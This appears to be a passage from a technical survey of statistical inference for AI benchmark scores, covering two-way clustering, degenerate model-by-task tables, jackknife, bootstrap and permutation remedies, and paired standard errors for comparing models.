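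The estimated standard error causes a larger problem. Each model's average is a(m)·b̄, so the variance clustered by model depends on the random quantity b̄. When all three terms of the two-way estimate are multiplied by GH, the variance clustered by model tends to Z₂², the variance clustered by task tends to Z₁², and the overlap term tends to 1. The estimate therefore tends to Z₁² + Z₂² − 1. Its average is the true value of 1, but it stays random however large the table is. It is negative when Z₁² + Z₂² is below 1, which happens with probability 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39.3%. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Analytic inference with two-way clustering*, give the same figure for an example of Menzel's.

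### Exchangeable tables and the degenerate case

Menzel's theory covers tables that are "separately exchangeable", meaning that reordering the models or the tasks does not change the joint distribution of the scores. An evaluator gets such a table by drawing models at random from one population and tasks at random from another. The models can differ greatly in ability, as long as nothing known before the test distinguishes one model from another. Like two-way clustering, the theory also assumes that scores sharing neither a model nor a task are independent.

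David Aldous and Douglas Hoover proved around 1980 that every table of this kind has the form

score(m, t) = f(α(m), γ(t), ε(m, t))

where all the α, γ and ε are independent random draws and f can be any function. Here α stands for everything lasting about a model, γ for everything lasting about a task, and ε for whatever is left in the cell, including the randomness of the answer. In the product table, f multiplies α by γ.

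The model effect is the expected score given α, minus μ, and the task effect is the expected score given γ, minus μ. The remainder is the interaction, which in this section includes the randomness of the answers. So the additive formula for scores from the first section loses no generality, but it guarantees only that its parts are uncorrelated. The interactions in two cells of one row can still depend on the same α. For the variance of the mean this makes no difference:

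V(mean) = σ²(M)/G + σ²(T)/H + σ²(I)/(GH)

*Uniform Inference for Two-Way Clustered Data* (Hounyo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies tables by the share of this variance that comes from the first two terms. If the share tends to 1 as the table grows, the table is nondegenerate, and its mean is normal under mild conditions. If the share tends to 0, the table is degenerate. In between, both kinds of terms matter. In the earlier example with 20 models and 500 tasks, the share is 0.00116/0.001167, or 99.4%, which is very close to the nondegenerate end.

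A degenerate table can still have a normal mean. If the scores are independent noise with variance 1, the mean is normal and has variance 1/(GH), the same variance as in the product table. An evaluator therefore cannot determine which distribution to use from the variance components alone.

### A shift too small to detect

An evaluator might hope to estimate the distribution of the mean from the data. Menzel proved that no method can do this with uniform consistency, meaning that no table size is large enough to guarantee a small error for every exchangeable table. The proof uses a slight change to the product table:

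score(m, t) − μ = a(m) · (b(t) + δ/√H)

The population of tasks now leans slightly towards geometry, so geometry models are slightly better overall. This gives model m an effect of a(m)·δ/√H, with variance δ²/H. That variance vanishes as the number of tasks grows, but it adds δ²/(GH) to the variance of the mean, which is the same order as the interaction's 1/(GH). The standardized mean tends to Z₁·(Z₂ + δ), with variance 1 + δ². With δ = 1, the variance is twice that of the original product table.

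Suppose we could observe b(t) directly for every task. Its average over H tasks has a standard error of 1/√H, so with δ = 1 the shift is one standard error. A 5% test would detect it only 17% of the time, whether there are 100 tasks and the shift is 0.1 or 10,000 tasks and the shift is 0.01. No test can reliably distinguish the two sequences of tables, yet their means have different limiting distributions, so any method that estimates the limiting distribution must be wrong for at least one of them.

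Menzel's own bootstrap, for example, is valid for any fixed distribution of scores because it first checks whether the model and task effects are large enough to matter. Hounyo and colleagues simulated it on tables with 100 rows and 100 columns. Its 95% intervals covered the true mean 95.9% of the time in the product table but 92.2% with the shift. The check classed the model effect as negligible, although that effect accounted for half the variance.

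### When many specialities restore normality

Thousands of published papers use two-way clustered standard errors. Chiang and Sasaki (2023), in *On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors*, argue that most of them are safe, because the product table has an unusually simple interaction. Real models may differ in their skill at geometry, long documents, rare languages and much else. The systematic part of the interaction is then a sum of products,

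λ₁·a₁(m)·b₁(t) + λ₂·a₂(m)·b₂(t) + … + λ_J·a_J(m)·b_J(t)

and the sum of many unrelated non-normal terms is close to normal. The key condition in their central limit theorem is that Σλ⁴/(Σλ²)² tends to zero. For J equally important specialities this ratio is 1/J. If one speciality dominates, it stays near 1 however many others there are.

If the specialities are independent, equally important and the only source of variation, we can work out how fast the problem fades. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is zero for a normal distribution.

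| Specialities | Excess kurtosis of the mean | Chance of a negative two-way variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 39% |
| 2 | 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.3% |

Chiang and Sasaki also offer a practical guide with sixteen cases, according to whether there are few or many specialities and whether model effects, task effects and cell-level noise are present. They advise against two-way standard errors in only one case, when specialities are few and the other three components are all absent. That is too generous. Adding noise to a single product gives a mean that tends to a mixture of Z₁·Z₂ and a normal variable, as Menzel showed, and such a mixture is not normal either. If the product accounts for a share w of the variance, the two-way estimate divided by the true variance tends to

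1 − 2w + w·(Z₁² + Z₂²)

which can be negative whenever w exceeds one half. Davezies and colleagues simulated a product with noise, where w was 0.8. The formula predicts a negative estimate in 31% of tables, and they found one in around 30%. The shifted table adds another qualification, that a model effect must be more than barely present to make the mean normal.

Yap (2024), in *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering*, proves that the mean is normal and the two-way variance consistent without requiring all rows to have the same distribution, or all columns. Exchangeability implies both, although one-way clustering requires neither. The theorem still assumes that scores sharing no cluster are independent, and it requires the variance of the sum of all scores to be large compared with the squared size of the biggest cluster. In a product table with K models and K tasks, both quantities equal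 K², so the theorem does not apply. For a complete table with similar numbers of models and tasks, a further condition requires model or task effects that do not vanish as the table grows. Yap's result therefore helps with models and tasks whose scores have different distributions, but not with degenerate tables.

### Wider intervals and random matchings

Davezies and colleagues propose calculating three standard errors, clustered by model, by task and two-way, and using the largest. In the product table, the mean is ā·b̄ and the standard error clustered by model is close to |b̄|/√G. Dividing the mean by this standard error cancels b̄ except for its sign, leaving √G·ā, which is normal. Clustering by model alone is therefore valid for this table, even though the tasks are sampled too, and using a larger standard error can only make the test more cautious. In nondegenerate tables, the largest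 of the three is asymptotically the same as the two-way standard error, so using it instead does not reduce the test's power in large samples.

The remedy widens the intervals for degenerate tables. Across the non-normal designs that Davezies and colleagues drew, the intervals were about 9% longer on average, and at most about 25% longer, than those from a valid one-way standard error. In the pure product table, the increase is more than 41%. The remedy can also fail when weak model effects, weak task effects and a product all matter at once. In one such design, the rejection rate peaked at around 11%.

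Negative variances are common enough to need a remedy. Davezies and colleagues re-ran one regression from each of 15 papers in the *American Economic Review* that used multiway clustering and had available data. In nine of them, the two-way variance matrix implied a negative variance for at least one combination of coefficients. Cameron and colleagues had suggested setting the matrix's negative eigenvalues to zero, but Davezies and colleagues show that with this fix, just rescaling a regressor can move the rejection rate from 0 to 1.

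Hounyo and colleagues avoid Menzel's result by changing the estimate itself. Their method works as follows when there are fewer models than tasks:

1. Pick a task at random for the first model. For each further model, pick one at random from the tasks not yet used.
2. Average the G selected scores. No two share a model or a task, so they are independent.
3. Repeat with new random choices until there are B such matchings, and average their means.

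A single matching needs only the textbook standard error, but it uses one score per model. Further matchings recover some of the lost precision. If σ² is the variance of a single score, the final estimate has variance

V(B) = V(mean) + (σ²/G − V(mean))/B

The first term is the variance of the ordinary mean, and the second comes from the random matchings. If the table is degenerate and B is much smaller than G, the second term dominates, and the error it describes is close to normal. If the table is nondegenerate, the ordinary mean is normal already. The estimate is therefore approximately normal in both cases and in between, without any need to find out which applies. Its estimated variance adds up nonnegative terms, so it can never be negative:

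(1 − 1/B) · (σ̂²(M)/G + σ̂²(T)/H + σ̂²(I)/(GH)) + σ̂²/(GB)

Hounyo and colleagues simulated 10,000 tables of each of four kinds. The results below are for tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, and give the coverage of 95% intervals in percent, followed by their mean length.

| Scores | One matching | 4 matchings | 21 matchings | Two-way clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 95.0 / 0.390 | 95.7 / 0.205 | 97.8 / 0.108 | 94.2 / 0.039 |
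| Row and column effects only | 95.2 / 0.553 | 95.0 / 0.551 | 95.0 / 0.551 | 95.0 / 0.551 |
| Product | 95.2 / 0.388 | 95.9 / 0.203 | 97.9 / 0.107 | 59.7 / 0.030 |
| Product with shift, δ = 1 | 95.1 / 0.390 | 95.7 / 0.207 | 97.9 / 0.113 | 72.8 / 0.044 |

Larger tables did not help two-way clustering. In the product table, its coverage was 61.9% with 25 rows and columns and slightly lower with 100. Most of the misses came from negative variance estimates, which Hounyo and colleagues counted as zero-length intervals. Matching kept its coverage in every design, but with independent noise its interval was 5.3 times as long as the two-way interval with 4 matchings and 2.8 times as long with 21. Hounyo and colleagues recommend the cube root of the number of rows as the default number of matchings, which gives 4 here.

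Using matchings substantially increases the standard error in an ordinary evaluation. In the example with 20 models, 500 tasks and five answers per cell, the mean has a standard error of 0.034. The default of two matchings raises it to 0.070, and six matchings raise it to 0.049, even though this table does not have the problem that matchings protect against. The estimate also depends on which matchings are randomly drawn. Two evaluators who each drew two matchings from the same scores would publish estimates that differ by about 7 percentage points on average.

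### Evaluation scores near the degenerate case

Interactions can break the normal approximation only when models and tasks are both samples. If a claim is about 20 named models, their average score on each task is an independent draw, so the usual central limit theorem applies to the 500 task averages. The normal approximation works for comparisons between two named models for the same reason.

The normal approximation is usually safe too for claims about the average score in a wider population of models, because models differ in general ability and tasks in difficulty. Davezies and colleagues show that the sum of the two one-way variances, divided by the overlap term, grows without limit in nondegenerate tables and stays bounded in degenerate ones. In the example, this ratio is about 0.001174/0.000017, or 69. In a product table, or one of pure noise, it would be around 2. A very large ratio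 is reassuring, but Menzel's result implies that we cannot tell from a moderate one which distribution applies.

The normal approximation is more likely to fail in regressions that include a constant for every model and every task. Menzel considers the failure untypical because it requires model and task effects close to zero and a substantial interaction between them. But these regressions create that situation by design, since the constants remove general ability and general difficulty from the scores.

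Suppose an evaluator asks whether extra mathematics training helps models on mathematical tasks in particular. The regressor is 1 when a model had the training and the task is mathematical, and 0 otherwise. In a complete table, removing the constants turns it into s(m)·q(t), where s and q are deviations from the average share of trained models and of mathematical tasks. Now suppose that the models also differ in their skill with long documents, a(m), and the tasks in length, b(t). The error in the estimated effect then contains the average of

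[s(m)·a(m)] · [q(t)·b(t)]

This is again a row term times a column term. If the training is unrelated to skill with long documents, and mathematical tasks are as long as others on average, both brackets have mean zero and the result is again the product table. If mathematical tasks are much shorter, the second bracket has a nonzero mean, which creates a model effect and makes the error normal. If they are only slightly shorter, the result is the shifted table, and the evaluator cannot tell which distribution applies.

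Random variation in the answers makes the estimate less precise but brings its distribution closer to normal. In the example, the interaction has variance 0.05 and a single answer adds 0.10, so with one answer per cell the interaction accounts for a third of the variance that remains after removing the constants. With five answers, the added variance falls to 0.02 and the interaction's share rises to 71%. If the interaction comes from a single speciality and no model or task effects are left, the formula for a product with noise implies that the two-way variance estimate is never negative in large tables with one answer per cell, but is negative in 26% of those with five. Negative estimates would be much rarer if the benchmark had several comparable specialities.

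Leaving out the task constants can also cause problems. Davezies and colleagues describe a regression whose regressor varies only by row and whose error has a column effect but no row effect, and find that the usual inference is highly distorted. A regression of scores on training compute has this form if compute explains all differences in general ability. In a complete table, task difficulty cancels from the estimated slope but remains in the overlap term, as in the earlier 3-by-4 table. With the example's variances, and the interaction treated as noise, the two-way formula gives 0.07 + 0.07 − (0.07 + 0.08) = −0.01, but the right value on the same scale is 0.07. Adding a constant for every task removes the 0.08, and the formula then gives the right value. The error also matters less if compute leaves some ability unexplained, because a residual model variance of only 0.001 would add 500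 × 0.001 = 0.5 to both the estimate and the true value.

### Models and tasks as exchangeable draws

Evaluators rarely draw models or tasks at random. They may choose ten leading models and ten small ones, so that a model's place in the table helps predict its scores. Yap's theorem allows for such differences but requires the models to be independent. Dependence is probably the more serious violation, because developers release successive versions of a model and train some models on the outputs of others.

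Matching does not solve this problem. It never uses a model or a task twice, but two versions of one model have similar abilities, so their scores are correlated even on unrelated tasks. Treating each family of models as a single row leaves few rows, which is also the drawback of clustering by developer. If 20 models belong to five families, a matching contains five scores, and the default number of matchings is one. Tasks that share a reading passage or a template need the same treatment.

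Selecting tasks by their difficulty for particular models creates a different violation. If a benchmark's builders discard every question that one model can answer, that model's row is no longer interchangeable with the others. Its average underestimates its performance on the original pool of questions, and standard errors do not correct this bias.

*Two-Way Clustering with Non-Exchangeable Data* (Jochmans, 2026) allows any two observations to be dependent, provided that the dependence vanishes as the distance between their indices grows. This assumption suits indices with a natural order, such as years. An evaluator could order models by release date, but one developer's models may remain similar for years, and most benchmark tasks have no natural order.

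## Inference with about a dozen models or benchmarks

A table that compares 15 models on 12 benchmarks may summarise many thousands of answers, but a claim about other models and benchmarks still rests on a sample of only 15 models and 12 benchmarks. Two-way clustering is unreliable at this size, as the earlier simulations with 10 by 10 clusters showed. *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2024) compares several remedies, and its March 2026 version uses a base design of 15 by 12 clusters.

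### Why the smaller count governs

With 12 benchmarks, clustering by benchmark estimates a variance from 12 averages. If those averages are normally distributed, the estimated variance has a standard deviation equal to √(2/11), or 43%, of its true value. With 500 clusters, it would be 6%. Adding tasks or repeated answers makes each benchmark's average more precise but doesn't increase the number of averages.

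MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2020) prove in *Wild Bootstrap and Asymptotic Inference with Multiway Clustering* that when errors are correlated along at least one index, the error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√min(G, H), not 1/√N, where G and H are the numbers of clusters along the two indexes and N is the number of observations. They also simulated tables with 10 clusters per index and from 400 to 102,400 observations. In the largest samples, a test without clustering rejected a true hypothesis more than 90% of the time. Of the six tests they compared, only the usual two-way test did not get worse as the number of observations grew.

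Even the smaller count can overstate how reliable inference is. MacKinnon describes two samples that each have 19 clusters of 500 observations, plus a twentieth cluster of 10 observations in the first sample and 10,000 in the second. The first sample behaves much like one with 19 equal clusters, but in the second, one cluster holds more than half of the data, and inference is likely to be very unreliable whatever the method. An evaluator who pools the answers from one huge benchmark and eleven small ones has the same problem.

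### Remedies, tried on a small table

The simplest remedy, which the earlier simulations already used, is to take the critical value from the t distribution with min(G, H) − 1 degrees of freedom. Here that is 11 degrees of freedom, so the critical value is 2.20 instead of 1.96. Theory that holds the number of clusters fixed supports the analogous rule for one-way clustering, but for two-way clustering the rule is only a convention. It also can't correct a standard error that is too small.

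The other remedies change the standard error. The 3-by-4 table used earlier to illustrate two-way clustering has no interaction, and the direct estimate of its standard error was 0.141. These are the alternatives, with the usual small-sample factors:

| Standard error | Variance | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered by model | 0.0033 | 0.058 |
| Clustered by task | 0.0167 | 0.129 |
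| Two-way, three terms | 0.0033 + 0.0167 − 0.0052 = 0.0148 | 0.122 |
| Two-way, two terms | 0.0033 + 0.0167 = 0.0200 | 0.141 |
| Largest of three | 0.0167 | 0.129 |

The two-term estimator can never be negative because it subtracts nothing, but it counts the interaction twice. There is no interaction here, so the estimator is exactly right. If the scores were independent noise, the estimated variance would be twice the true variance, and a 5% test would reject only 0.6% of the time.

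Eigenvalue repair, which Cameron and colleagues suggested, splits the estimated variance matrix of the coefficients into directions and sets any negative variances to zero. With a single coefficient, this turns a negative variance into a useless standard error of zero. With many coefficients, the repair can raise the standard errors of coefficients that had no problem. The result also depends on how the analyst codes the constants, so choosing a different model as the baseline can change the standard error of an unrelated coefficient.

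Like Davezies and colleagues, MacKinnon and colleagues propose using the largest of the three-term two-way standard error and the one-way standard errors. In large samples, the two-way standard error can't be smaller than a one-way standard error, so MacKinnon attributes a smaller estimate to sampling variation and advises against believing it. Taking the largest also guards against a variance estimate that is positive but almost zero, which would make nearly any estimate look significant.

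The cluster jackknife measures how much the estimate changes when one cluster is missing. For 15 models and 12 benchmarks, it works as follows:

1. Drop one model, estimate the regression again, and repeat for each of the 15 models.
2. Calculate V(model) = (14/15) · Σ (estimate without model m − full estimate)².
3. Do the same for the 12 benchmarks and the 180 cells, replacing 14/15 with 11/12 and 179/180.
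4. Combine the results as V(model) + V(benchmark) − V(cell).

For the average of a complete table with equal clusters, the jackknife standard errors equal the conventional ones, so the jackknife would change nothing in the 3-by-4 table. The jackknife matters when clusters differ in size or influence, or when a regression has many coefficients. An influential cluster pulls the fitted line towards its own scores, which makes its residuals too small, and dropping the cluster removes this effect. The distortion is worse when the variance has three terms, the two one-way variances minus their overlap. The one-way variances are estimated from 15 and 12 clusters and are often much too small, while the overlap is estimated from 180 cells and is nearly right. Subtracting the overlap therefore leaves a total that is too small by an even larger proportion.

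When models and benchmarks have their own constants, dropping a model leaves no data to estimate its constant. Stata's general jackknife command discards such runs by default, which here would mean every run. MacKinnon and colleagues keep the run and set the missing constant to zero. Subtracting benchmark averages from all scores before dropping a model is also wrong, because the averages still include the dropped model's scores.

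None of these remedies adds information. In the 3-by-4 table, the t distribution has 2 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 4.30, so the largest-of-three interval is 0.5 ± 0.56. That covers every possible average, from 0 to 1.

### Fifteen by twelve clusters

The base design has 9,000 observations, an average of 50 per cell. The regression has ten regressors and a constant for every cluster, for 36 coefficients in total. The constants would absorb an ordinary random effect, so MacKinnon and colleagues gave each cluster two random effects, one for its odd-numbered observations and one for its even-numbered ones. The constants remove the average of the two effects but not the difference between them. In a capability table, the two groups of observations could be multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

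A parameter γ controls how unequal the clusters are in size. At γ = 0 they are all the same size. At γ = 2 the clusters of the longer index range from 223 to 1,443 observations, and the cells from 6 to 253. At γ = 4 the largest cluster of each index is about 40 times the size of the smallest. For each setting, the simulation generated 100,000 data sets and tested a true hypothesis on each at the 5% level, with critical values from the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom.

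Conventional two-way tests rejected noticeably too often even with equal clusters, and their rejection rates rose sharply with γ, while those of the jackknife tests hardly changed. At γ = 4, the three-term jackknife rejected 6.12% of the time and the largest-of-three jackknife 5.35%. Using the conventional variance for the cells instead of the jackknife variance saves a lot of computing, and it lowered these rates to 5.55% and 5.08%. The two-term and eigenvalue-repaired versions of the jackknife rejected well under 5% of the time when clusters were equal, because they enlarge a standard error that is already about right.

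Conventional tests deteriorated more slowly when only one index had clusters of unequal size. Most complete capability tables are like this, since benchmarks differ in size but every model answers the same tasks. Conventional tests also got worse as MacKinnon and colleagues increased the number of regressors correlated within clusters from 1 to 16, while the jackknife tests rejected slightly less often. With five regressors, the three-term jackknife's rejection rate stayed close to 5% even with 10 clusters on one index and 8 on the other. Conventional tests detected real effects more often, but only because they rejected more often whether or not there was an effect.

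The evidence for the jackknife in regressions with a constant for every cluster comes from simulations, because the existing proofs don't cover these regressions. The simulations used normal errors with equal variances, unlike the errors in right-or-wrong scores.

Negative variances were uncommon for the coefficient of interest. They occurred most often in a separate experiment in which errors were uncorrelated within clusters. With 15 by 12 clusters, 2.60% of the conventional variances and 2.1% of the jackknife variances were negative; with 30 by 24 clusters, the shares were 0.24% and 0.16%. MacKinnon and colleagues counted each negative variance as a rejection, which raised the reported rates. The full variance matrix differs because, in the base design, the two one-way matrices can cover at most 15 + 12 = 27 of its 36 directions. In at least nine directions, only the subtracted term remains,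 which is why eigenvalue repair changed so much in these regressions.

Empty cells, which are common on public leaderboards, made most existing errors in rejection rates larger, whether the test rejected too often or too rarely. In the most extreme setting, where 270 of 300 cells were empty, the three-term jackknife rejected 6.20% of the time and the largest-of-three jackknife 4.53%.

### Artificial minimum wages

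MacKinnon and colleagues also tested the methods on real errors, from the earnings of 28,599 young men who had recently immigrated to Canada. The data cover 12 years and 10 provinces. The provinces are so unequal that a standard measure puts their effective number at 4.5; for years it is 6.5. In each of 100,000 runs, they added an invented minimum wage to the regression, one that stayed constant for a while and then rose, as real ones do. These are the shares of runs in which a 5% test found an effect, in percent:

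| Standard error | Conventional | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Clustered by year and province cell | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| Clustered by year | 59.6 | 54.3 |
| Clustered by province | 30.2 | 9.0 |
| Two-way, two terms | 14.5 | 2.5 |
| Two-way, three terms | 24.3 | 6.5 |
| Largest of three | 23.2 | 5.7 |

The largest-of-three rule barely helps with conventional standard errors, because all three are too small. The jackknife accounts for most of the improvement. It also changes the conclusion about the real minimum wage, whose effect has a p-value of 0.014 with conventional two-way clustering and 0.081 with the jackknife.

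### Flipping the signs of residuals

A bootstrap replaces the t distribution with one simulated from the data. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps the regressors and generates new errors:

1. Estimate the regression with the tested hypothesis imposed, and save the fitted values and residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each cluster. On heads, reverse the signs of all its residuals.
3. Add the new residuals to the fitted values, estimate the regression again and calculate its two-way t statistic.
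4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of simulated t statistics that are larger in absolute value than the real one.

If one coin toss per model decides whether to flip the signs of all that model's residuals, they keep their relative signs, which preserves the correlation within models. But two models' residuals on the same benchmark are flipped independently, so the correlation within benchmarks disappears. Tossing a coin for each benchmark instead preserves the correlation within benchmarks but removes the correlation within models.

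MacKinnon and colleagues prove that the bootstrap can still be valid in large samples, because the t statistic divides by a standard error that adapts to whatever correlation the data contain. This argument holds only with the three-term standard error. If the real errors are correlated within models or benchmarks and the coin tosses are by cell, the two-term standard error is right for the real data but too large by a factor of √2 for the simulated data. The bootstrap critical value then falls from 1.96 to 1.39, and a 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 17% of the time. Tossing coins by model can also fail if the real errors are correlated only within benchmarks.

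In their simulations, wild bootstrap tests were generally much more reliable than ordinary t-tests. But the later jackknife study calls the method not entirely satisfactory because it loses some of the correlation, and recommends the jackknife with t critical values.

### Resampling rows and columns

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) resamples the table's rows and columns. To bootstrap a table of 15 models and 12 benchmarks, we draw 15 models with replacement and, independently, 12 benchmarks with replacement. The new table contains the original cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. A model drawn twice fills two identical rows, and empty cells stay empty. We build many such tables and use the variance of their averages to estimate the variance of the original table's average.

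This procedure counts the interaction about three times. Let w(m) be the number of times we draw model m, and v(t) the number of times we draw benchmark t. The average of a resampled complete table is

(1/(GH)) · Σₘ Σₜ w(m) · v(t) · score(m, t)

The benchmark counts always sum to H, so they cancel from the model effects, which contribute Σ w(m)·M(m)/G. Since w(m) has a variance close to 1, the variance of this sum is about σ²(M)/G, as it should be. The same holds for benchmark effects. The interactions, however, keep both counts. Writing w = 1 + a and v = 1 + b, the weight on an interaction differs from its original value of 1 by

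w·v − 1 = a + b + a·b

The three terms are uncorrelated and each has a variance close to 1, so each adds about σ²(I)/(GH) to the bootstrap variance. The true variance contains this amount only once. The interaction here includes the randomness of the answers in a cell.

McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, gives the exact expected value:

(1 − 1/G)·σ²(M)/G + (1 − 1/H)·σ²(T)/H + (3 − 2/G − 2/H + 1/(GH))·σ²(I)/(GH)

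With 15 models and 12 benchmarks, the last factor is 2.71. If all the variance came from interactions, the standard error would be 1.64 times too large. But the model and benchmark parts of the estimated variance are 7% and 8% too small, so where they dominate, the standard error is 3% to 4% too small. Owen describes the method as mildly conservative, which is accurate for large tables but not for every small one.

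Owen designed the pigeonhole bootstrap for much larger data, such as 100 million film ratings from Netflix. Resampling individual ratings from that data would understate the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 56,200. Sunday ratings averaged 0.02 stars higher than Tuesday ratings, a difference about eight times its pigeonhole standard deviation, so it was real, though small. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the approach to more than two indexes. With prompts as a third index, the product of three counts has seven varying terms, so the bootstrap would count the variance from an interaction of model, benchmark and prompt about seven times.

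### Why no simple bootstrap is exact

McCullagh proved that this overcount is not just a flaw of one procedure. The proof covers any scheme that resamples a table without looking at the scores when choosing the draws. Once the draws are fixed, the new average is a weighted sum of the original scores, so the bootstrap variance is a quadratic function of those scores and, like any variance, cannot be negative.

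Now consider the estimates that would be right. Only one quadratic function of the scores has the correct expected value and ignores the order of models and benchmarks:

(MS(model) + MS(benchmark) − MS(interaction)) / (GH)

Here MS stands for the mean squares from an analysis of variance, which measure the variation between models, between benchmarks and in the residuals. This function can be negative, but a bootstrap variance cannot. For the two models that each solve only the task the other fails, the function equals (0 + 0 − 1)/4 = −0.25. McCullagh extends the argument to large tables, where every quadratic estimate that is consistent for all sizes of the three variance components can also be negative, so no simple bootstrap is consistent in all cases. The pigeonhole bootstrap fails when model and benchmark effects are negligible.

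The proof leaves two approaches open. One is to choose how to resample based on the scores, as in Menzel's bootstrap. The other, for an analyst who already has a consistent standard error, is to bootstrap the t statistic instead of the variance. McCullagh shows that this works in large samples. Owen mentions a third option, subtracting twice the variance obtained by resampling individual scores, but the result can be negative.

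### Shuffling models and benchmarks

All of these methods rely on approximations that improve as the table grows. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (Guo, Toulis and Wang, 2026) gives a test that is valid for a table of any size. In the earlier question about extra mathematics training, the regressor marks trained models on mathematical benchmarks. To apply the test, we keep this regressor fixed and shuffle whole rows and whole columns of the scores.

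The test assumes that, given the regressors, reordering models or benchmarks does not change the joint distribution of the errors. If the training has no effect and there are no other regressors, the real table is one of many equally likely orderings. Its test statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled ones, so it is in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This result does not require a normal distribution, a variance estimate or a minimum number of clusters. The errors can be products of model and benchmark traits, for which the normal approximation fails, provided those traits are unrelated to the regressors.

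Other regressors complicate the test, because shuffling the scores also shuffles their contribution. Guo and colleagues solve this in three steps:

1. For each shuffle, remove everything that the other regressors, in their original or shuffled order, could explain.
2. Calculate the statistic for the real scores after each of these removals, and keep the smallest value.
3. Compare it with the statistics from the shuffled scores. The p-value is the share that are at least as large, counting the real table as one of them.

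Using the smallest value can only raise the p-value, so the guarantee survives, but the test loses some power.

Evaluation scores can violate the assumption because their variance often depends on the regressors. Families of related models also violate it. Guo and colleagues give a version of the test for unequal variances that relies on a different symmetry. If some cells are empty, the test uses only a block of models and benchmarks with no empty cells, which may discard much of a sparse leaderboard. The test also can't provide an interval for a plain average score, because shuffling rows and columns leaves the average unchanged.

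## Two models on the same tasks, with repeated answers

Most evaluation claims compare two named models, such as a new release and its predecessor. Both models are fixed and only the tasks are sampled, which avoids most of the difficulties of crossed tables. Later work on evaluations builds on the formulas in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024).

Miller treats the n questions of a benchmark as draws from an unseen population. A model's score on question i is s(i) = x(i) + ε(i), where x(i) is its expected score on that question and ε(i) is the randomness of the answer. The standard error of the average is

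SE = √( Var(s)/n )

For right-or-wrong scores, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Var(s) already includes the differences in difficulty and the randomness of the answers, so one answer per question is enough to calculate it. If the model answers each question several times, s(i) is the average of those answers. Miller notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models applied the right-or-wrong formula even to fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

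When questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, Miller adds the products of residuals from different questions in the same group:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s(i) − s̄)(s(j) − s̄), summed over all pairs i ≠ j within a group

This is the one-way clustered variance from econometrics, applied to an average. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on two reading benchmarks, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The standard errors are in percentage points. The last column gives the correlation within groups, calculated from Moulton's formula as if all groups were the same size, so it is somewhat too high for the two reading benchmarks.

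| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

To compare models A and B, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question and applying the same formulas to the differences. The result also follows from the two separate standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores:

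SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 · SE(A) · SE(B) · Corr(s(A), s(B))

Dropping the last term gives the unpaired standard error, which is right when the models answered different questions. With more than two models, an analysis of variance replaces the paired test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that with two models, the F statistic from this analysis is the square of the paired t statistic.

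In an invented example of Miller's, one model leads another by 2.5 points on a maths benchmark but trails by 3.1 on a programming benchmark and by 2.7 on MGSM. The paired standard errors are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points respectively, so only the maths difference is significant. The MGSM result depends on accounting for clustering. The simple standard errors, which ignore clustering, are 0.9 for each model. With the stated correlation of 0.37, they would give a paired standard error of about 1.0, and the 2.7-point difference would look significant.

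### Data noise and prediction noise in a difference

The gain from pairing depends on how much the same questions are hard for both models. Sida Wang measured this for more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, first released in December 2025 and later revised. The variance of a difference between two models' scores splits into data variance and prediction variance, just as the variance of one model's score does. The paired data variance is the variance, across questions, of the expected difference between the models, so difficulty that both models share cancels out. The paired prediction variance is the sum of the two models' answer variances, with no cancellation, because the models' answers are drawn independently.

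With one answer per question, most of the benchmarks follow a simple rule:

Var(A − B) ≈ Var(A) = p(1 − p)

where p is the accuracy of model A. The standard error of a paired difference is therefore about as large as that of a single score, and not √2 times as large, as it would be without pairing. Wang explains the rule with a model in which A and B have the same chance u of solving any given question, and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions. That distribution puts most questions close to "always solved" or "never solved". The average of u(1 − u) is then p(1 − p)/2. Each model contributes that much answer noise, which adds up to p(1 − p). The other half of each model's variance is difficulty, and it cancels.

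The rule applies to models of similar accuracy, because Wang excluded pairs that clearly differed. It is less accurate on multiple-choice benchmarks when models score near chance and their scores behave more like independent guesses.

At the usual sampling temperatures of 0.7 to 1, paired prediction noise is typically larger than paired data noise, so averaging several answers per question greatly reduces the standard error. Wang's example uses models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. All figures are in percentage points.

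| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the smallest detectable difference modestly, but doing both reduces it by a factor of three or more. The Llama 3 report gave unpaired 95% intervals of about ±7 points for each model on this benchmark, which are too wide to support many of the report's comparisons.

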